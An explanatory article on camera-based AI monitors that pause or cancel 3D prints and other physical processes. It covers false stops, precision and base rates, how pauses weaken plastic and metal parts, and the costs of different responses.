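# AI monitors that stop physical processes, and who answers for false stops

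## What an automatic stop is and how it can be wrong

An automatic stop occurs when a monitoring system interrupts a physical process without first getting a person's approval. The monitor is usually a camera with an AI model that checks for visible signs of a fault. Such monitors are now used on 3D printers, laboratory robots and production lines, and their stops range from a pause that an operator can resume to a cancelled job. Stopping a faulty process saves material and machine time, but a false stop, which interrupts a process that has no fault, can spoil work that would have come out well.

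Desktop 3D printing supplies many everyday examples. A typical printer melts a plastic thread and lays it down in layers. If the plastic misses the object, it piles up in loose loops, which users call spaghetti. Bambu Lab, a maker of such printers, builds a spaghetti detector into several models. In a thread on the company's forum, *Spaghetti detection AI got worse?*, one owner described losing 18 hours of printing after the detector paused a job. The owner said the printer did not hold its temperature, and the layers printed after the pause were visibly shifted. The pauses came most often with black plastic and a gyroid infill, a wavy lattice that fills the inside of an object. The owner wondered whether the lattice looked too much like a tangle, and another user thought so too. Their guess is plausible, since Bambu Lab's help page for spaghetti alerts includes a picture of a false alarm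 that the company attributes to an infill pattern.

### From the camera to the halt

A monitor works in five steps: capture, score, decision, stop command and recovery. Obico, a company whose software watches printers of many makes through an ordinary webcam, describes the early steps. The software captures a frame, typically every 30 to 60 seconds. A neural network, which Obico trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures of good and failed prints, turns the frame into a score for how likely a failure is. The software then compares the score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the software sends a notification and, depending on the owner's settings, also pauses the printer.

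A single frame is weak evidence for stopping a long job, because the monitor has so many chances to be wrong. An 18-hour print at one frame a minute yields 1,080 frames. If one false alarm were enough to stop the job, and the risk of a false alarm were independent for each frame, the model could raise only about one false alarm in 26,000 frames to keep false stops down to 4% of good prints.

Makers therefore tend to design monitors that use more than the latest score. Bambu Lab's H2D printer pools the results of the last ten frames and reports a failure only if enough of them are positive and the suspect regions lie in consistent places. QIDI's *Spaghetti detection*, a help page from another printer maker, describes a similar check on position. A persistence rule, which requires the alarm to last for several frames, filters out errors that come and go, such as a passing reflection, but it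 offers less protection against false alarms caused by a lattice that stays in view for an hour.

A monitor can also pause a process or just alert the user instead of stopping it. On Bambu Lab's printers, errors stop the task, warnings pause it, and information alerts leave it running. A possible tangle too mild to justify a pause triggers an information alert, and the user decides what to do.

A stop command has to do more than halt the printer's movement, since a hot nozzle resting on plastic does damage. According to Obico's *Printer settings*, the owner can set the software to switch off the nozzle heater, pull the filament back a little and lift the nozzle clear of the print during a pause. The software can also switch off the heated bed under the object, but the page advises against this for ABS, a plastic that warps and comes loose as it cools. The page explains that these precautions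 matter because a pause may come while the owner is asleep and last for hours.

Whoever finds the machine then has to handle the recovery. A workshop guide from Princeton University tells users to inspect the print, clear away loose filament and restart if the print looks sound. The heaters must be back at temperature before anything moves, and the object must still be stuck to the bed.

The first three steps determine whether a stop is false, and the last two largely determine its consequences. The model's error alone would only have delayed the black gyroid print, but cooling during the pause spoiled the part.

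### Four outcomes

A monitor can produce four outcomes, depending on whether the process has a fault and whether the monitor stops it. A justified stop interrupts a process with a real fault. A false stop interrupts a process without a fault of the kind the monitor checks for. A missed fault is a real fault that the monitor did not act on, or acted on too late to help. A correct silence lets a process without a fault continue.

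The same machine can make both kinds of error. In *H2D appears to be false spaghetti alerting*, another thread on the Bambu Lab forum, Pete reported three stops during one print where he could find nothing but a thin wisp of filament. He had also seen the nozzle drag a large lump of tangled plastic without any alert. Lower sensitivity would have helped with the false stops but probably made missed failures more likely.

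To count false stops correctly, an inspector has to judge the process as it stood at the moment of the stop. Someone who looks at the gyroid print the next morning and sees shifted layers may record the stop as justified, even though the stop caused the defect. The faults the monitor is meant to catch also have to be listed before the counting starts. Obico says its standard detector does not cover clogged nozzles, so if a clog ruins a print, the owner will call it a missed fault and the vendor will call it out of scope.

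Four further terms describe how a monitor performs over many jobs. The base rate is the share of jobs that are faulty. Recall is the share of faults that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its stops that are justified. The false-stop rate is the share of good jobs that it interrupts. People often confuse the false-stop rate with the share of stops that are false, but the two can differ greatly.

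A monitor might catch 90% of failed prints and stop 4% of good ones. If 50 of 1,000 prints fail, it makes 45 justified stops and 38 false ones (4% of 950), so its precision, the share of stops that are justified, is 45 out of 83, or 54%. In a more careful workshop where only 10 prints in 1,000 fail, the same monitor would make 9 justified stops and about 40 false ones, and its precision would fall to about 18%.

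| | 50 failures in 1,000 prints | 10 failures in 1,000 prints |
|---|---|---|
| Justified stops | 45 | 9 |
| Missed faults | 5 | 1 |
| False stops | 38 | about 40 |
| Correct silences | 912 | about 950 |
| Precision | 54% | 18% |

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-stop rate *f*:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For this monitor, false stops outnumber justified ones when the base rate is below about 4.3%. To get back to 54% precision in the careful workshop at the same recall, its makers would have to cut the false-stop rate from 4% to about 0.8%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, because the monitor handles about 96% of the prints correctly in both workshops. In the careful workshop, a monitor that never stopped anything would be 99% accurate.

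Real base rates vary enough for this to matter in practice. *Evaluating the printability of stl files with ML* (2025) cites a study in which 33% of prints by untrained users failed, compared with 6% for users who had gone through training materials. Failure rates also vary by machine. Formlabs' *Independently Tested Reliability of Form 4 and Other Resin 3D Printers* gives rates of 1.3% for the company's own Form 4 and 13.8% and 25.3% for two cheaper rivals. An outside laboratory ran the tests, but Formlabs wrote the procedure and sells the Form 4, and it reports a 94% success rate among customers, well below the laboratory's 98.7%. These printers also harden liquid resin instead of melting filament, so their failures look different on camera. The figures are still a useful guide to the range of base rates. The monitor from the example would have a precision of about 23% at the Form 4's laboratory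 failure rate and 88% at the worst rival's.

A precision figure means little without the base rate, and a count of successes means even less. Obico reports more than 800,000 detected failures among its users. This shows that the detector catches some failures, but calculating recall would also require the number of missed faults, and calculating precision would require the number of false stops. The company declines to publish a single accuracy number because results depend heavily on camera, lighting, geometry and filament. That is a fair reason, but it means buyers have to measure the monitor's accuracy on their own prints.

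A monitor with low precision can still be worth using. In the careful workshop, nine caught failures come with about 40 false stops, so the monitor is worthwhile if a caught failure saves more than about 4.4 times what a false stop wastes. Raising the threshold produces fewer false stops but more missed faults. On most printers the owner adjusts the threshold through a sensitivity setting, where low sensitivity means a high threshold. QIDI suggests low sensitivity for unattended overnight prints, to reduce false pauses. This advice is not obviously right, because nobody is there to notice a fault that the monitor misses.

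A threshold is easier to choose when the monitor is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% turn out to be faulty. Obico says that its second-generation model is better calibrated, but gives no figures. Calibration also depends on the setting as well as the model. In the example, a stop has a 54% chance of reflecting a real failure in one workshop and an 18% chance in the other, so a score that is accurate in the first will overstate the danger in the second.

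### Protecting the product and protecting people

The monitors described so far protect a product. Machines also have functions that protect people, and the two can look alike from outside because both may stop the machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The interlock on a machine's guard fits this definition because someone may lose a hand if it fails, whereas a failed spaghetti detector wastes the owner's plastic.

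A safety function is rarely needed but must work when it is, so designers prefer simple conditions that they can test fully. They also try to ensure that a broken part leads to the safe state, in which the process can do no harm. They accept that this causes some false stops, which the process industry calls spurious trips. A quality monitor, by contrast, can rely on a statistical guess about a picture, because its owner only needs it to save more than it costs.

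Guard interlocks are also held to a stricter standard. Bambu Lab can state on its help page that spaghetti detection is not foolproof and let owners turn it down or off. A manufacturer could hardly do the same with a guard interlock. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must show that a machine meets essential health and safety requirements before they sell it, and for some listed categories an independent assessor must take part.

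The two kinds of function can also interfere with each other. Prusa, a Czech printer maker, explains in its help page *Safety and safety timer messages* that its printers cut all heating after 30 idle minutes. The rule needs no camera and makes no estimate. In *Pausing Print on Octoprint does not stop heating safety feature*, Seb_the_printer (2022) complained about the timer on an older Prusa model. When he paused a print through OctoPrint, a program that controls printers from a separate computer, the timer kept running and switched off the heat after about 20 minutes, which ruined prints he could otherwise have saved. He asked for a way around the timer, but another user advised against it because a house fire costs more than any amount of filament. Both had a point, because switching off the heat was safe for the house but ruined the print. If a monitor paused a print through OctoPrint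 overnight, the same timer would presumably switch off the heat.

European law on AI now makes a similar distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, provides that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, contrasts AI that optimises a plant's energy use with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. A detector sold only to save filament would seem to count as quality control, unless its stops could leave a heated machine in a dangerous condition. One camera may serve both purposes. The H2D's chamber camera checks for spaghetti during printing and for open flames during laser work.

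### The parties behind a stop

Up to five parties may have to answer for a stop. The detector vendor supplies the model and its scores. The machine maker builds the equipment that receives the stop command and determines how well it can pause and resume. The integrator connects the monitor to the machine. The operating firm runs the process, chooses the sensitivity and decides whether anyone will be nearby. The person on shift inspects the work and decides whether to resume.

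With a Bambu Lab printer, one company fills the first three roles, and at home one person fills the last two. Other installations divide the roles among more parties. Continuous Print, an add-on that runs a queue of jobs through OctoPrint, applies its own rules to Obico's alarms. If an alarm comes late in a print, it pauses the queue until a person responds. One supplier's software therefore raises the alarm, another's determines the response, and a third company's printer must carry it out.

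It can be hard to trace the damage through such a chain. *Question for those that use Spaghetti Detective with the Mini* (PendingPeril, 2022) describes a false stop during an overnight print on a Prusa machine. (The Spaghetti Detective is Obico's former name.) When the owner resumed the print in the morning, the bed did not heat. A member of the vendor's team replied that during a pause only the nozzle cools, unless the user has changed the default. If that is right, the false alarm came from the vendor's model, but the cold bed came from a setting, the printer or the link between them. The print still looked likely to finish. If it had failed, the owner could reasonably have complained, but it would not have been obvious who was responsible.

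## Choosing what the monitor may do, and what an interruption costs

If the monitor on that Prusa printer had been able to only send a message, the false alarm would have taken just a moment of the owner's attention. Whoever sets up a monitor decides in advance how drastically it may respond. The table lists seven possible responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What it prevents | What it damages | Can the operator undo it? |
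|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing at the time | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Notify | Further loss, if someone reads the message in time | The recipient's time and, after many false alarms, attention | Yes |
| Skip one object | Loss of the other objects in the same job | The skipped object | Rarely |
| Pause at the next safe point | Further waste while someone decides | Surface and strength at the layer where the job stopped | The job can resume, but the mark remains |
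| Hold at temperature | Further waste, and most of the damage from cooling | Sometimes the material; heaters stay on unattended | Mostly, for a limited time |
| Cancel | Use of the remaining material and machine time | All the work so far | No |
| Cut power | Harm from heat, motion or electricity | The job, and sometimes the machine | Not for the job |

A log entry doesn't prevent any loss on the day, but it lets the operating firm compare the monitor's alarms with the finished parts before giving the monitor any power to act. A notification helps only if someone is awake and close enough to act on it, so it works well in a staffed workshop but badly overnight.

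A machine that makes several objects at once can skip one of them. A plastic printer can leave out the failed object and carry on with the rest, which may keep one tangle from spreading. In a metal printer, a part that curls upward can catch the blade that spreads the powder, so dropping that part may save the whole build. If the alarm was false, the firm loses one object, and the others may change slightly. *Six-sigma Quality Management of Additive Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the shape and placement of neighbouring parts affect how fast a metal part cools. Leaving one out also makes every later layer quicker to print, so the remaining parts have less time to cool between layers.

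The monitor should normally wait for a safe point before pausing, such as the end of a layer, when the nozzle can move clear of the object. Waiting wastes a little more plastic if the fault is real. There may not be time to wait if the fault could wreck the mechanism.

Holding the work at temperature avoids most of the cooling that a plain pause causes, but it can still do harm. In *Influence of process instabilities and elevated temperatures*, nylon parts made from powder kept their strength under slow loading after a pause without heat loss or oxygen leakage, but became less resistant to impact. A hold also leaves a hot machine unattended, and a safety timer like Prusa's would end an overnight hold long before morning.

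Cancelling discards everything made so far to save what remains, so it makes sense only when the diagnosis is fairly certain. Cutting the power is a response to danger, so a camera that checks print quality should rarely control it. On a printer that uses plastic filament, a power cut also stops the fan that cools the upper end of the nozzle assembly. Heat can then spread upward, soften the filament there and jam the machine.

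### When standstill is not the safe state

Cutting the power is safe only if the process does no harm once everything has stopped, which is not true of some chemical reactions. In an automated laboratory, for example, a pump may slowly add one reagent to another in a reaction that gives off heat, while a stirrer mixes them and a coolant carries the heat away.

Suppose a camera monitor mistakes harmless foam for the start of a boil-over and switches off the whole station. The pump stops, but so do the stirrer and the coolant. Unreacted reagent remains in the vessel, and the temperature may keep climbing. If the reagent has settled into a separate layer, much of it may react at once when someone restarts the stirrer.

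The safe state for this process is a stopped pump, with the stirrer and coolant running until the reagent has reacted. The monitor should therefore control only the pump. Whoever writes a stop command has to list what must keep running as well as what must stop.

### What a pause does to plastic

A pause in a plastic print usually leaves a visible line. Plastic seeps from the nozzle during the pause, and the object shrinks a little as it cools, so the next layer does not quite line up with the one below. The line may be the only damage to an ornament, but a part that carries a load may also be weaker there.

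The weakness comes from the way printed layers join. *Mesostructure, Toolpaths and the Finite-Element Prediction Gap in the Flexural Response* describes how a neck forms between two strands of plastic where they touch. The neck grows while the plastic is above its glass transition temperature, and the joint gains strength as molecules diffuse across the boundary. Below this temperature, which is about 60 °C for PLA, the most common printing plastic, and about 105 °C for ABS, the plastic turns from rubbery to rigid.

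*Effect of Bead Geometry and Layer Time on Microstructure and Thermomechanical Properties* measured how the time between layers affects the strength of large-format prints made from thick beads of plastic composite. In one set of prints, the bond between layers had a strength of 44 to 48 megapascals (MPa) when a new layer was added every 60 seconds. At 240 seconds per layer, it fell by roughly half or more, to between 13 and 23 MPa. The bond weakened once the beads had cooled to their glass transition temperature. The smallest bead reached that temperature in about 116 seconds and had already lost strength at a layer time of 120 seconds. The two larger beads took 122 and 126 seconds to reach it, and they kept their strength at a layer time of 120 seconds.

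An interruption may weaken a print less on a desktop printer, because the strands are much thinner and cool within seconds. Even in an uninterrupted print, the layer below has often dropped under its glass transition temperature, and the fresh plastic has to warm it up again. After a long pause the whole object is cold, so the fresh plastic has more warming to do, but the bond would have been below full strength even without the pause.

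The direction of the load also matters. *Mesostructure, Toolpaths* found that specimens printed upright were the weakest in bending, because the stress pulls across the boundaries between layers. A pause halfway up a hook printed upright is therefore more worrying than a pause in the same hook printed flat. The paper also cites measurements of local stiffness in a printed specimen, which was 500 MPa in the middle but only 220 MPa at the top, farthest from the heated plate, where the layers adhered poorly. Keeping the bed hot during a pause probably helps less as a print grows taller.

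### What a pause does to metal

In laser powder bed fusion, a common way of printing metal, a blade spreads a thin layer of powder and a laser melts the shape of the part into it. An inert gas such as argon keeps oxygen away. A build can take days, and Moser, Brenner and colleagues (2025) note in *Influence and handling of process interruptions in PBF-LB of AlSi10Mg* that small companies often cannot afford qualified staff on site around the clock. A machine that pauses on a Friday evening may therefore stay paused for the weekend.

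As the machine cools, the metal shrinks, so the first powder layer after the restart is thicker than usual and the laser may not melt it all the way through. The laser's optics cool too, which Moser and colleagues believe causes a small aiming error after the restart. In their specimens, the error left a step of about 0.1 mm in the surface, and such a step concentrates stress as a notch does.

Aerospace firms generally throw away interrupted builds. *Powder Bed Fusion Interruption Study*, a Boeing-sponsored student project by Tanaka, Davitt and colleagues at the University of Washington, describes this as current practice and a massive waste. *Contribution of Build Interrupts in Laser Powder Bed Fusion*, which Conall Wisdom presented from the same university, also reports that most manufacturers reject interrupted parts. Both attribute the practice to a lack of knowledge about the effects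 of interruptions.

Their own tests gave little reason for it. Both used Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy common in aircraft, and paused the build for eight hours. Tanaka and colleagues measured a tensile strength of 1,102 MPa with the pause and 1,111 MPa without it. Wisdom's tests showed no difference in tensile properties, in the energy needed to break a bar with a sudden blow, or in porosity on X-ray scans.

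Mahtabi, Yadollahi and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Process Interruption During Laser Powder Bed Fusion*, tested a longer pause in the same alloy, stopping a build for 24 hours with the platform heated and the chamber closed. X-ray scans showed a significantly larger volume of defects near the pause, and the interrupted bars stretched less before they broke. Only one of them broke at the pause. With three bars in each group, such differences are hard to tell from chance.

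Results for the aluminium alloy AlSi10Mg conflict more clearly. Mahtabi and colleagues found much the same tensile strength after pauses of 15 minutes, 12 hours and 24 hours, whether or not air got in, although about half of the interrupted bars broke near where the build had paused. They report that one earlier team saw no effect after an hour's pause, and that *The influence of a process interruption on tensile properties of AlSi10Mg samples* (2019) found strength and hardness 10% lower.

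Tensile tests pull a bar apart once, but many parts fail through fatigue, as repeated loads open up a crack. The step in the surface does more harm under repeated loads than in a single pull. Moser and colleagues compared uninterrupted AlSi10Mg bars with bars from builds they had paused for ten hours. Left as printed, the uninterrupted bars could bear 80 MPa for 200,000 cycles and the interrupted ones only 60 MPa.

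They then tried three quick repairs. Five minutes of blasting with glass beads raised the fatigue strength of the interrupted bars to 128 MPa, even though most of the step remained. Tumbling them with abrasive stones gave 97 MPa. Grinding by hand removed the step completely but gave only 101 MPa, probably because it left an uneven surface and exposed pores underneath. A blasted bar from an interrupted build outperformed an untreated bar from an uninterrupted one. But blasting raised the uninterrupted bars to 185 MPa, so if a firm blasts all its parts anyway, a pause would still reduce their fatigue strength by about 31%.

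*Impact of a process interruption on tensile properties of SS 316L parts* (Stoll, Spierings and Wegener, 2019) reports that interrupting a print reduced the tensile strength of 316L stainless steel by about 17.5% in bars printed upright and 11.5% in bars printed flat. Scanning the old surface with the laser three times before the restart, instead of once, made no difference. To imitate the insertion of a sensor, Stoll and colleagues opened the chamber, removed some of the powder and refilled it. They suspect that uneven powder after the refill caused the unmelted spots they found in the broken bars. A monitor that pauses a sealed machine would not disturb the powder in this way. Even the weakened upright bars, at 589 to 599 MPa, were about as strong as conventionally made steel, at 586 MPa.

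In *Effect of defects and a build pause on fatigue life*, Richardsen (2023) tested the fatigue of 316L printed with a two-hour pause. The shift in the part was significant, but other flaws typical of printed metal could still determine where a part failed. A conference abstract on the work, *Effect of a Build Stop on the Fatigue Behavior* (Richardsen, Ramirez Lujan and colleagues, 2023), adds that the effect of a stop depends heavily on the shape of the parts and their layout on the platform.

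Differences in set-up probably account for much of the disagreement:

| Study | Alloy | Pause | Conditions and restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and colleagues | Ti-6Al-4V | 8 hours | Gas off, chamber cooled to room temperature; bars machined before testing |
| Mahtabi and colleagues | Ti-6Al-4V | 24 hours | Chamber closed, platform heated; bars as printed or machined, some heat-treated |
| Mahtabi and colleagues | AlSi10Mg | 15 minutes, 12 hours or 24 hours | With and without air; platform heating off only for 12 hours, then height adjustment and trial powder layers; bars as printed |
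| Moser and colleagues | AlSi10Mg | 10 hours | Chamber closed, heating and gas off; 15 minutes of reheating and several powder layers by hand; at least ten bars per variant |
| Stoll and colleagues | 316L | At least 60 minutes | Chamber open, parts at room temperature, powder refilled; five bars per batch, machined before testing |
| Richardsen | 316L | 2 hours | Fatigue tests with surfaces as printed |

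On this evidence, a part can probably survive a pause in a closed chamber if the firm will machine every surface and load it lightly. A part that keeps its printed surface and faces repeated loads may not survive, so pausing it can cost as much as cancelling it.

According to Wisdom's abstract, the pauses were simulated and did not come from real machine errors. This limitation matters less for judging false stops, because a false stop also pauses a machine that was working properly. The experiments are therefore better evidence about false stops than about breakdowns, and they suggest that scrapping every interrupted build is too strict. But to relax that rule, a firm needs to be able to establish that a given stop was false.

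### A cost sheet for one job

Machine time can easily cost more than powder. *Six-sigma Quality Management of Additive Manufacturing* reports that titanium powder can cost several hundred dollars a pound or more, and that a cylinder 8 mm wide and 60 mm tall takes nearly three hours to print. In titanium, that cylinder would weigh about 13 grams. At $300 a pound, the metal would cost about $9, while three hours on a machine that costs $60 an hour would cost $180.

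The cost sheet below uses invented prices for a 40-hour metal build. Machine time costs $60 an hour, and powder and gas cost $15 an hour, so the whole run costs $3,000. Clearing the machine and setting up again costs $200, and inspecting a finished build costs $300. Resuming a build after a false stop takes an hour of machine time and $190 of labour to restart the build and blast the parts. The fault in this example ruins the whole build, and inspection catches it at the end if the monitor does not.

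| Cost | 10% complete | 50% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stop, build scrapped | $500 | $1,700 | $2,900 |
| False stop, build resumed | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Justified stop | $500 | $1,700 | $2,900 |
| Missed fault | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Saving from a justified stop | $3,000 | $1,800 | $600 |

A missed fault costs the same whenever it begins, because the machine still runs to the end. It would cost far more if a faulty part passed inspection and failed in use. A justified stop costs as much as a false stop that leads to scrapping, since the firm loses the same hours of work. But with a justified stop, the fault had already wasted those hours, and the firm avoids wasting the rest of the run.

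If the firm scraps every interrupted build, the case for stopping weakens as the job goes on. When a build is 10% complete, a justified stop saves six times what a false stop wastes, but at 90% a false stop wastes almost five times what a justified stop saves. A stopping threshold that suits the first hours is therefore too low for the last ones.

If the firm can resume its builds, a false stop costs $250 at any stage, and a justified stop saves more than $500 even when the build is 90% complete. Most of the cost of a late false stop therefore comes from the rule that stopped builds are scrapped. The $250 figure holds only if the resumed part is still good enough for its job, which is doubtful for an as-printed part under repeated load.

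The time of day also affects the costs. Suppose the monitor pauses the build in the evening with four hours left, and nobody arrives until morning. After a false stop, those four hours of printing move into the working day, and the cost of resuming rises from $250 to $490. A justified stop then saves only $360 in powder, gas and inspection, because nobody is there to start another job on the free machine. At these prices, pausing an overnight build this late saves money only if there are at least seven justified stops for every five false ones. Otherwise the firm would do better to let the build finish and have someone check the log in the morning.

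## Detecting a failed 3D print with a camera

Automatic pauses save money only if enough of the monitor's alarms are justified. A detector for desktop printers works from a small, often badly lit picture, so its makers put much of their effort into deciding when to distrust its detections.

### How a picture becomes an alarm

Obico's *How To Train a Smart Detective* (2019) describes an early version of its detector, built on YOLO, a general-purpose program for finding objects in pictures. YOLO draws boxes around regions that look like tangled plastic and gives each box a score. In one sample frame it correctly boxed three regions, one of them a tangle's reflection in the glass bed, but it also marked the grill of a fan as two more tangles. The fan's boxes scored low, so a threshold could have removed them, but Obico warns that such mistakes don't always score low.

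The developers trained the network on pictures in which they had drawn boxes around the tangles. They looked through its mistakes, adjusted the pictures or the settings and trained it again, hundreds of times. Adding pictures without tangles helped. Converting every picture to greyscale lowered the network's mean average precision, a measure of how well its boxes match the real tangles, from 60% to 42%. The developers had expected the conversion to make the colour of the plastic irrelevant.

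The software then has to combine the scores of successive frames. According to Obico's *How can I test if the failure detection actually works?*, it only observes for the first several minutes, and it ignores any tangle it sees then for the rest of the print. To test it with a ball of loose plastic, an owner must let a print run for at least five minutes, then leave the ball on the bed for a couple of minutes. Obico's *Failure detection false alarms* adds that the detector learns to discount patterns that recur from print to print. In effect, the software looks for a lasting change from what is normal for that printer. This helps it ignore a fan grill, but it may also treat a print that fails in its first minutes as part of the background.

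SimplyPrint, a service for managing printers remotely, builds up an overall score from several detections. Its sensitivity setting controls how fast that score grows, so at low sensitivity the printer wastes plastic on a failed print for longer before the alarm goes off.

Obico's model can also run without these safeguards. Fexiven's *bambu-obico* packages it for owners of Bambu Lab printers to run on a home computer. The program checks every frame and by default raises an alert at a score of 0.30. Its listed settings include no rule that the score must stay high for some time before an alert. If the scores were calibrated, about seven in ten alerts just above the threshold would be false. That rate may be acceptable for phone notifications, but it is hardly acceptable for cancelling prints.

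A detector can also miss a fault because it is not running. Obico's cloud service charges for detection by the hour, and Obico's *What is AI Detection Hour and how does it work?* explains that detection pauses when the hours run out, while the printer keeps printing. Free accounts get 10 hours a month, so an 18-hour print would run without detection for at least the last eight hours.

### Severity and position

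Bambu Lab's printers send the owner a message when they detect a possible mild tangle of plastic, and pause for a possible severe one. After a message, the owner can continue the print, cancel it or, if only some of the objects on the plate have failed, skip those. Bambu Lab recommends clearing away the loose plastic first so it doesn't spoil the other objects.

Having two levels of response, a message and a pause, makes sense because an unneeded message wastes a minute, while an unneeded pause can mark the print. But a fault's severity doesn't show how certain the detection is, since a small tangle may be unmistakable and a large patch of infill may look only vaguely like a tangle. Bambu Lab describes the fault behind the message as both possible and not severe enough for a pause, so the owner cannot tell whether the printer has found a small fault or a doubtful one. At night nobody may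 read the message, and a real tangle can then grow until it is severe enough for a pause.

QIDI says its X-Max4 printer captures frames at a fixed interval and marks suspect regions, but confirms a failure only after enough detections in consistent positions. The position test should filter out reflections of the moving print head, but like a persistence rule, it does little to prevent false alarms from infill. It may even cause the printer to miss a tangle that sticks to the nozzle and moves with it.

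The X-Max4's detector currently works only with light-coloured filament on a golden build plate, with the chamber light on. These conditions give good contrast, but the detector can't catch failures in prints made with black filament.

### Faults that leave a visible trace

Obico's standard detector looks for large failures in the middle of a print. Obico gives a fairly frank account of where it struggles:

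| Fault | Visible sign | When the camera tends to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti | Loose, tangled strands | At the start, when there are few strands |
| Detachment from the bed | A gap under the object, or a changed shape | While the object is only slightly lifted |
| Layer shift | A sideways step in the object | When the camera looks straight down |
| Blob on the nozzle | A lump of plastic | When the lump is small |
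| Clog or too little plastic | Often none until the print is badly damaged | For most of the fault's development |
| First-layer fault | Thin, uneven or poorly stuck lines | When the camera views the whole print from a distance |

Obico has developed a separate system for the first layer, which uses a camera near the nozzle to examine each line of plastic as the printer lays it down. A camera with a wider view does not capture enough detail for this. In *Towards Smart Monitored AM* (2021), for example, the camera recorded 6.67 pixels per millimetre, so a strand 0.4 mm wide would cover fewer than three pixels.

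More cameras would reveal faults on the far side of an object. *Real time fault detection in 3D printers using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they also cost more, take more work to install and remain sensitive to lighting, and proposes listening to the printer instead. Sensors for sound, movement and electric current reliably detect certain large faults but miss many others, according to Brion and Pattinson (2022) in *Generalisable 3D printing error detection and correction via multi-head neural networks*. Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani (2024) write in *LLM-3D Print* that stringing, in which the nozzle leaves fine hairs between parts of an object, is easy to see but gives such sensors little to detect. A workshop that loses many prints to clogs should therefore consider adding a second kind of sensor before it makes its camera more sensitive.

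### Why a good print can look like a failed one

Some false stops happen because a normal object, such as infill or the temporary supports under overhanging parts, resembles a tangle. Obico's users have also reported false alarms from bed clips, a flower vase, the logo on a popular printer's bed and the print head's reflection in the glass. Scraps of an earlier failed print can also trigger an alarm. Obico says this is technically not a false alarm, but a stop would still interrupt a print that was going well.

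Other false stops come from a poor picture. Backlighting, shadows and flicker can cause detection errors, and a shaking camera blurs the frame. Transparent filament and dark prints on a dark bed give little contrast, which can hide faults. Obico also lists low contrast among the causes of false alarms.

Owners can reduce false stops by lowering the sensitivity or by improving the picture. It makes sense to improve the picture first, because better light can also reduce missed faults, which lower sensitivity cannot do. Obico calls lighting the most important factor in detection quality and recommends a ring light or a diffuse overhead lamp. The camera should sit slightly above the print and to one side, on a mount that does not move with the print head, and the printing area should fill most of the frame.

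Infill needs a different remedy because its lattice can look like a failure even in a sharper picture. *Towards Smart Monitored AM* compares a photograph of each layer with a computer-generated picture of how that layer should look, so a lattice that belongs to the design counts as normal. Its tests covered six kinds of failure, including spaghetti, shifted layers and a foreign object on the print, each paired with a correctly printed layer. The method requires an accurate rendering that lines up with the photograph.

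### What Obico's figures allow one to calculate

In 2019, Obico reported that months of work by its developers had raised recall from 45% to 69% and precision from 21% to 61%. It also reported that mistakes per 100 prints, counting both false alarms and missed failures, had fallen from about 23 to 6.9.

Together these figures imply that about 9% of prints failed. For each real failure, a detector with 69% recall and 61% precision misses an average of 0.31 failures and raises about 0.44 false alarms, or 0.75 mistakes in total. Dividing 6.9 mistakes per 100 prints by 0.75 gives about nine failures. The detector would have missed about three of those and raised about four false alarms. The old detector's figures imply a failure rate of about 10%, so the two sets agree reasonably well. These estimates assume that Obico measured recall and precision on whole prints, not single pictures.

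The company has since rebuilt its model and now publishes only relative figures. Obico's *Next-Gen AI Failure Detection Is Here* (2026) reports 63% fewer missed failures and 56% fewer false alerts than the previous model. Changing the threshold alone would normally reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so if both fell on the same prints, the new model is better at telling good prints from bad ones.

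The new model's miss rate depends on the old model's, which is unpublished. With 63% fewer misses, the new model would miss 3.7% of failures if the old one missed 10%, and about 15% if the old one missed 40%. According to the announcement, the new engine also catches nearly two-thirds more failures, but that is a different quantity. Cutting misses by 63% raises catches by 63% only if the old model missed half of all failures.

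Suppose the improvement applied to the monitor in the careful workshop, where 10 prints in 1,000 fail. That monitor caught 90% of failures and stopped 4% of good prints. It would now make about 10 justified stops and 17 false ones, instead of 9 and 40. Its owner would be much better off, but nearly two-thirds of its stops would still be false.

Obico says it has caught 800,000 failures in over 80 million hours of printing, or roughly one every 100 hours. This rate counts only the failures Obico caught, and converting it to a rate per print would require knowing how long the prints lasted. The total predates the new model's general release on May 1, 2026, so it mostly describes the older models.

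SimplyPrint bases its estimate of money saved on the cost of prints that were cancelled, or had objects skipped, after an AI alert or pause. If the monitor cancelled a good print, SimplyPrint would seem to count the loss as a saving.

### Changing the settings while the printer runs

A monitor that can tell why a print is going wrong may be able to correct the problem. Brion and Pattinson built such a system, CAXTON, which uses a webcam aimed at the nozzle. To train it, they had eight printers change their settings at random and labelled each picture with the settings in use. This gave them about 1.2 million labelled pictures from 192 objects without anyone judging them by eye.

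CAXTON's network classifies four settings as low, good or high: plastic flow, print head speed, nozzle height and nozzle temperature. It was right 84.3% of the time on test images and was least accurate on temperature, at 78.3%. Brion and Pattinson argue that these figures understate the network's value as a controller. A nozzle that is too high and a flow that is too low both leave gaps between the printed lines, and changing either setting can close them, but only one answer is scored as correct.

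The system takes a picture every 0.4 seconds and keeps a list of recent predictions for each setting. It changes a setting only if enough predictions agree, and makes a larger change when the agreement is stronger. It then waits for the printer to confirm the change before making new predictions, so it does not correct the same fault twice.

Brion and Pattinson gave two copies of a chess rook badly wrong settings halfway through printing, and only the corrected copy finished. They also started six spanners with the same bad settings. Of the three without correction, one came off the bed and the other two had a very poor surface. The three corrected spanners all finished, although their first layers showed flaws from before the corrections took effect. These trials involved few objects and deliberate errors in settings that the network had been trained to recognise. Brion and Pattinson report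 that the system occasionally corrected a print that didn't need it, which left an imperfection.

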